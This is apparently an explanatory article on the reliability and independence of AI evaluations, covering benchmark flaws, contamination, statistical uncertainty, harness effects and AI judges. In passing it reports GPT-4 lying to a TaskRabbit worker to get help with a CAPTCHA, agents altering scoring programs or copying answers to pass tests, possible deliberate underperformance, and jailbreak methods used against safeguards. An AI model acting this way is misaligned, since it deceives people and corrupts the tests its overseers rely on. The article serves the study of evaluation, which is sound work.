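# How reliable are AI evaluations, and how independent are the bodies that carry them out?

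## What is an AI evaluation, and what decisions rest on it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The evaluator gives the system questions, tasks or staged situations, records what it does, and scores the results by a fixed rule. AI companies run evaluations while they train a model and before they release it. Government institutes, nonprofit organisations, consultancies and university researchers also run them, with or without the company's help. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text, and they have to test a model to learn what it can do because they can't tell from its design.

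Engineers at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, divide a test into parts. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt at it is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's outputs vary between runs. A grader is the logic that scores a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the model's intermediate reasoning and tool use. A score can still be misleading. Anthropic's engineers describe a model that failed an evaluation as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had foreseen.

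### The main kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation asks what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped. A propensity evaluation asks what it tends to do when left to choose. In practice evaluators use six main kinds of test:

- Benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as astronomy, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 a score of 70.0%.
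- Expert red-teaming: specialists attack a system in search of flaws, usually without a fixed list of questions. Cybersecurity experts under contract to OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but did poorly at writing programs to exploit them.
- Agent task: the model receives a goal and tools and works through many steps by itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, connected GPT-4 to a program that could run code and investigated whether the combination, with a little money and a cloud server, could earn more and set up copies of itself.
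- Human uplift study: researchers compare how well people do at a task with an AI system and without it. OpenAI's red-teamers made a rough early attempt when they put the same questions about weapons proliferation to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours.
- Propensity test: evaluators look for unwanted behaviour that nobody asked for. Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
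- Safeguard test: testers try to get past the protections around a model. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes researchers who use role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning to make a model answer what it should refuse.

These kinds of evaluation overlap. In one of ARC's tasks, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC was testing a capability, whether the model could get human help, but the transcript also contains a lie. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples it published, and a single selected transcript cannot show how often a model would deceive someone if left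 to itself. To measure that, evaluators would have to run a propensity test across many situations and count the deceptions.

### One test, from question to score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had for some time used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle tests one or two skills, whereas a real attack on a company chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a test to find out whether a model could complete such an attack from start to finish, and published the result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

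The test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The goal is to steal protected data from an internal database. The steps include scouting the network, stealing passwords and other credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring.

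A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators also need a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In the original version of this test, the harness ran a loop. The model reasoned about what to do and issued a command, the simulated network returned a result, and the model reasoned again. The model could use the programs in Kali Linux, a standard kit for security testers. When the record of an attempt grew very long, the harness condensed it so that the model could continue. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

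Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI reported alongside these figures that the simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. The test supports this modest claim because the simulated network was itself small and weakly defended. AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

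A month later AISI ran the same test on a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which still had the same product name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six completions in ten attempts, twice as many as before, and three in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A score therefore belongs to one version of a model, in one harness, with one budget, and is incomplete without those details.

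### Elicitation and thresholds

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It can involve better prompts, better tools, extra training or more computing time. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of shorter tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and it also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. ARC's early work on GPT-4 had a similar weakness. ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, but ARC could not give it extra training for the task and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable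 judgement would require both.

The accuracy of a test matters a great deal when a company has tied its conduct to the result. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give serious help with building a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or limit release. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must take those steps before going further. If testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, it can seem to fall below the threshold, and the developer won't add the safeguards. A test that overstates the danger can lead the developer to hold back a useful product for no good reason.

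### What people decide on the strength of the results

AI companies are the most frequent users of evaluations. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that they test a model, fix problems and test again before deciding whether to release it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, if a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the launch. A developer can also restrict a strong model to selected users. This delays wider access, though perhaps not for long, because AISI expects that capabilities now under control may become more widely available.

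Governments also act on evaluation results. After its findings on Mythos Preview, AISI advised British organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. The trade press treated the report as an official warning, as in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House commitment to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

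The public learns of most results through system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that developers publish with new models. The GPT-4 card compared an early version of the model with the one OpenAI launched, and described the tests, the changes OpenAI made between the two versions and the weaknesses that remained. Some cards don't let readers check the work. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

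### Who does the testing, and how an audit differs

The company that built a model does much of the testing. Developers know their systems best and can test at every stage of training, but they are also judging their own product. Customers may test too. A hospital, for instance, can try a model on its own kind of paperwork before paying for it, but customers often rely on published benchmarks instead. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) list procurement guidelines among the places where benchmark scores now guide decisions, and they doubt that such scores are very informative about performance in use.

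A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built the system nor is buying it. Such bodies bring specialist knowledge and a different perspective, and they don't need the developer's consent. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's testing team, says it evaluated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 without company involvement. Some third parties now work as embedded evaluators inside a developer, with access to internal systems or staff. OpenAI named four such evaluators in November 2026, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. A third party is not necessarily independent, because independence also depends on money, access and the freedom to publish.

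An audit is broader than an evaluation. It assesses a company's systems, practices and claims against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Even if AISI's network test were flawless, it would not show whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks people not to say that it "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because that early work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement and gave no meaningful oversight.

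*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes what a real audit might require at four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, with remote access to several versions of the model and limited inside information. A fuller audit takes months and adds internal documents, deeper access to the system and staff interviews. At the highest level, auditors verify continuously and look for active deception, so that even the parties to a treaty could rely on their findings.

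### A short history

For most of its history, AI testing was academic. Researchers compared methods on shared benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 (2009) and ImageNet for image recognition, then GLUE (2018) and MMLU (2020) for language. Anyone could download the early language tests to a laptop and run them in a few hours. By 2022, running HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford University, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. The first large outside test of an unreleased model for dangerous abilities began in August 2022, when OpenAI started recruiting experts to probe GPT-4. The group grew to more than 50 people, in fields from chemistry to law. ARC's agent tasks were part of that effort, and OpenAI published the findings in March 2023. The company conceded that its choice of experts had probably shaped which risks they saw. Most were highly educated and had ties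 to English-speaking Western countries.

Governments became involved in AI evaluation at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and ten company participants backed collaboration on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023), and Britain launched the institute that is now AISI. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for judging safety. Eleven weeks later, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argued that the tests were not yet reliable enough for this role. It gave the example of recent results on the MMLU benchmark. Google's Gemini Ultra had taken the top score with a new way of prompting, but GPT-4 was still ahead under a different method, in which a model answers 32 times and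 the majority counts. Within days, a third method from Microsoft produced another record. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, made a similar appeal that March and opened with the example of Volkswagen cars that polluted less whenever they were being tested. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) welcomed Apollo's call, with some remarks about repeating work already done.

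### What mature measurement looks like

Apollo compared AI testing to aviation, where pioneers mainly wanted to get off the ground reliably. Informal norms came next, and detailed, enforced safety standards arrived only after about 1960. Older fields suggest five features of a measurement that people can safely base decisions on.

The first is agreement on what the test measures, which can take decades to reach and can later change. The car industry began by blaming drivers for crashes, then turned to the "crashworthiness" of the car, and European rules later widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists. Mature fields also know the size of their errors. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to say, for example, that a bad outcome has a chance below 1 in 10,000 in normal use. Procedures must be reproducible, so that a second laboratory following the same instructions gets the same answer.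 Mature fields also go back to check that results predict what happens outside the laboratory. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approval, and Weidinger and colleagues recall that such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Finally, somebody has to check the testers, through accreditation or an equivalent. AI has little of this so far. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies they assess, though several have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1.

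The comparison with cars and medicines has limits, because a language model has no single purpose and can respond differently to the same input twice. Immature measurements can still be useful. Early thermometers gave different readings, and their makers learned from the differences how to build better ones. Stosz complains about transparency but still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, thinks tests have already given fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

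How closely AI testing meets these standards depends on four further questions: whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity), how far a numerical score can be trusted, whether anyone can test a model that can tell it is being tested, and whether the results predict real-world harm.

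## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers could not observe personality directly and so had to show that their questionnaires measured it. AI researchers cannot observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the argument behind a benchmark as a chain in which the designers start from a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon.

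Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Bean and colleagues think GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but the chain can still break at each link:

- Phenomenon: GSM8K's designers say the problems demand both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer does not reveal which of the two the model lacked.
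- Task: some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American competition that bans calculators. Its authors pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not predict how a model copes with large ones.
- Metric: a model can reason correctly and still lose the mark because it wrote the answer in the wrong format.
- Claim: a good GSM8K score supports a statement about school mathematics, but people sometimes cite it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

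### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, wanted to know how common such breaks are. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that did not test what language models can do, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a form on the definition, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

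About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the designers took questions only from datasets they had at hand (convenience sampling), and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

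These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers again, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it omits most of the tests that companies and government institutes build for themselves, including many that matter most for safety decisions. A benchmark without a formal definition can still produce useful scores, but the review does show that designers seldom give readers enough information to judge whether it does.

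Its eight recommendations follow the chain. Designers should define the phenomenon, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. If they reuse an older dataset, they should admit its limits. They should also prepare for contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data), compare models statistically, study models' errors and explain why the test is valid. Error analysis is probably the most revealing of these. A reasoning test is working if models fail it because they can't reason, but failures over formatting or ambiguous wording point to a fault in the test.

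### Errors in leading tests

Several well-known benchmarks contain many faulty questions. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software from public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. Its repair must pass two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the fault is fixed and the other that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI knew that the original 2023 version had flaws, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

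OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported eighteen months later that many faults had survived. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. The most common flaw was a test so strict that it rejected correct repairs. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault and still fail. In another, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.

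The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. That is still enough to make the benchmark unreliable for the strongest models. The best score had reached 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and a large part of those could have been faulty. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, so the audit is a poor guide to how often the tests make the opposite error and accept bad repairs.

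OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. Criticism began the next day with an online post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, where one person who had checked the full set reported that 15–24% of the cases were unsolvable and that the maintainers had not replied to a complaint. OpenAI then published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human judgement marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers who examined the suspect tasks put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. By then developers had been reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores for at least eight months, and the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

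If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model did, so it must have passed some broken tasks. A few of these had tests so loose that an incomplete repair would pass. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, which led the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

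Mathematics tests have had similar trouble, though they look easier to mark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems. In January 2026 Epoch corrected two problems in the hardest group, including one whose grading program marked right answers wrong (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected set appeared on 12 June 2026, about a year and a half after the first version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in total, or 42% of the original 350.

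Expert review before release did not prevent these errors, and in each case the flawed benchmark stayed in use while developers published scores on it. It is encouraging that OpenAI and Epoch both looked for faults in benchmarks they had made or promoted, and published what they found. Stronger models helped them, because a model can now read every problem, test and failed attempt in a benchmark far more cheaply than a team of engineers can.

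### Contamination and saturation

A contaminated test partly measures memory, because a model that has read the solutions during training can reproduce them. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its problems and solutions are on the public internet, where developers gather training text.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix after being given only the task's identification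 number. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

Contamination can happen without bad faith. Bean and colleagues point out that developers also adapt their methods to any popular test over the years, which has much the same effect even if no questions leak. Other researchers checked GSM8K fairly directly by writing new problems of the same kind, and models scored significantly lower on them. To limit contamination, designers can keep some questions secret, generate new ones regularly, or plant a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and filter it out. However, outsiders can't check secret questions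 for errors. FrontierMath was almost entirely private, and the scale of its faults came to light through Epoch's own review.

Tests can also become saturated, which means that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Faulty questions make this happen sooner because they lower the real maximum below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's audit suggests that the test was running out of fair questions, so the small gain doesn't necessarily mean that progress in AI programming was slowing. Near the top of such a test, the model that gains the last few points may be the one that has memorized the most solutions.

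### Scoring by outcome alone

Most tests of AI agents record only whether the final result was right. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or a fail doesn't give enough information to support the conclusions people draw from it. They read hundreds of agent logs and compared the patterns they saw with reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes.

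The logs showed that some scores were too high because agents had looked up the answers online, copied a later version of the code, or altered the scoring program so that it reported success. Others were too low because of broken tools or rigid marking. In some evaluations, tool errors contributed to more than half of the failures. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, marking that allowed too little numerical variation led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

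τ-bench has suffered from both kinds of error. In its airline section an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and must follow the airline's rules. ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, reports that an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of the airline tasks. It has no grasp of the ticketing policy, but in many cases the right outcome is to leave the bookings alone. Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite problem on the same section. They counted only the tasks that an agent completed in all five of five attempts, and concluded that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could do. A pass rate by itself would have revealed neither fault.

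A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how much damage an agent does during a task. A coding agent that fails because it misplaced a character gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of a project. A pass can be just as uninformative. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

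Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks will not fully solve the problem, because no designer can foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will find more of them. They also argue that how an agent reaches a result can matter, even if a user cares only about the result. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it, but a safety assessor would want to know the difference.

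Evaluators often use another language model to read logs, because there are too many for people to read. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared one such judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with the built-in scoring of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The judge passed 92.3% of the attempts that the built-in scoring had failed. In many of these, the agent had committed to a change too early. The built-in scoring detected this because the designers had specified the expected changes in advance, which is often impossible outside a benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model and a stronger one might do better, but the result is a good reason to check any automated judge against human readers before relying on it.

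Mathematics tests can mark either the final answer or the whole proof. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a correct answer earns full marks whatever the quality of the argument. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which experts met at Harvard for two days and read complete proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline. Marking proofs is closer to what mathematicians mean by solving a problem, but it is slow and expensive, and competent graders can disagree.

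### Do flawed tests still rank models correctly?

A defender of benchmarks can argue that, despite all these faults, the tests still put models in roughly the right order. The FrontierMath correction supports this. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed broadly similar. A buyer can still use a flawed test to choose the better of two models if its faults affect every model equally. Averaging over many tests should help further, since different tests are unlikely to have the same faults.

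The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this reasoning. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, using a method related to the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty β and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

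A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score about 88%. Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two models that have never taken the same test by using other models that share tests with each of them. The method still works when models saturate easy benchmarks, because harder ones can replace them on the same scale.

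The index works only if different tests largely agree, and they do up to a point. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from a suite called BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.93 for two similar puzzles about looking up details in a list, and 0.11 for the least similar pair.

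This kind of agreement shows that the tests have something in common, but not what it is. Kearns first used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and models with more parameters, the usual measure of size, tended to score higher on it. Kearns thinks this factor is mostly a proxy for size, though a researcher might call it general intelligence. Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several separate abilities, each ability influences the scores along an S-shaped curve, and some of the variation counts as measurement error. This produced three main factors, which Kearns associates with simple counting and parsing, with common-sense and verbal judgement, and with keeping track of many steps.

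The evidence for the new model is mixed. It fitted the data better than the older approach on measures that penalise complexity. But a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve seems to explain most of the improvement. Kearns also held back one set of puzzles at a time and tried to predict the top scores on it. The average error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the best existing method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single set of puzzles accounts for about 70% of it. The thesis gives good reason to doubt that a common factor is a general ability, but its case for the three factors it proposes instead is weaker.

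Rankings are also less reliable when an error affects some systems more than others. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. For one type of harness, the grading program graded only conversations that ended in certain ways and recorded the rest as failures. Correcting the error raised the harness's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap with its rival. Contamination can distort rankings in the same way, because developers train on different text. Chance adds to the uncertainty. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) traced about 54% of the variation in their agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same set-up.

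Even a perfect ranking of models isn't enough for some of the most important decisions. A combined index can help a company choose the better of two coding assistants, but a developer with a capability threshold needs to know whether its model can do a particular dangerous thing. The FrontierMath correction raised the models' scores but left their order much the same. An error of that kind in a test of dangerous abilities could put every model on the wrong side of the threshold.

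## How far can a score be trusted as a number?

Even if every question on a test is fair, the score is still uncertain, because it depends on which questions the designers happened to choose and how the model happened to answer them. Statisticians call this sampling error. It is the easiest kind of uncertainty to calculate, but most benchmark papers leave it out.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard statistics to tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the designers could have written. The true score is the average that the model would get on the whole pool. If a test has n questions and the model gets a share p of them right, the standard error of the score is

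SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The best score on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 77.5% to 84.3%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many problems. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the error that faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified add.

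The formula holds only for independent questions. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 answers carry much less information than answers to 2,500 separate problems would. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between answers in the same group. If the answers within each group always agreed, each group would count as a single question. In results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, it hardly changed.

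People usually want to compare two models. If both have answered the same questions, Miller advises subtracting one model's score from the other's question by question. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. Miller gives an invented example in which two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions, with a correlation of 0.5. The paired method gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points for the difference, so the first model is very probably better. On a programming test of only 164 questions, the same two models differ by more, 3.1 points, but the interval runs from 7.2 points in one direction to 1.0 in the other. That gap could easily be chance.

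Evaluators can also reduce the standard error by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### Three successes in ten against six in ten

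Tests of AI agents are expensive, so evaluators often run only a few attempts. When AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the older one succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten. That is too few attempts to establish that the newer version was better.

The simple formula for the standard error works badly with so few attempts. If a model failed all ten, the formula would give an error of zero, as if nobody could doubt the result. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

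(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and about 31% to 83% for six in ten. The older version could therefore have a true success rate of 50% and the newer one a rate of 40%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among twenty attempts, and in 62,120 of these the split between the versions is at least as uneven as six and three. If the versions were equally capable, every placement would be equally likely, so the p-value is about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This doesn't show that the versions were equal, because ten attempts each are too few to detect even a large improvement reliably. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have a four-in-five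 chance of a significant result.

AISI could get more information from the same attempts by comparing how many steps the model completed in each. However, all the attempts took place on one simulated network, which in Miller's terms is one question asked many times. The intervals account for chance differences between attempts, but they can't show how the model would do on a different network.

### How the harness changes a score

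A score can also change when testers use a different harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

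A larger budget doesn't explain the difference, because the higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower one about $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A larger budget does raise the score on other tests, as it did for GPT-5.5 on AISI's long tasks.

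OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company because the model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. In one of the benchmark's games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history.

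The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A comparison between models requires the same harness for both. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The better harness is more informative for judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, because an attacker is free to use it.

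Sol's record in mathematics was a clue that weak elicitation had lowered its score on simple puzzles, but evaluators won't always have such a clue. They can still check whether the model ran out of tokens, whether its tools worked and whether a different harness helps. If they adjust the harness too much, they risk fitting it to the test itself. METR reduces this risk by choosing and adjusting its harness on a small set of development tasks, then measuring performance on a separate, larger set. A model might also underperform deliberately, and a better harness wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

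### Errors from AI judges

An AI model that marks answers adds errors of its own. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of the answers that really are correct and wrongly accepts a share f of those that are not. If the true pass rate is p, the judge will report

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly will score about 44%, and one that answers 60% correctly will score about 61%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 20 points to 17, and adding more questions will not correct this. Evaluators can estimate the judge's two acceptance rates by having people mark a sample of the answers, then use them to estimate each model's true score. If the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, this correction works only if evaluators estimate the acceptance rates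 separately for each model.

Some judges are much worse than the one in this example. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 92.3% of the attempts that τ²-bench's built-in scoring had failed. If the built-in scoring was right and this rate held for other agents, an agent that failed every task would still get about 92% from this judge, so the score would be almost useless for assessing the agent.

Judges can also make progress look slower than it is. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports growing evidence that some apparent plateaus in benchmark scores come from judging errors. Stronger models should make better judges, but they also produce work that is harder to judge. Models did worse than humans when METR recently asked them to score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026),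 a summary of the magazine's coverage.

### METR's time horizon

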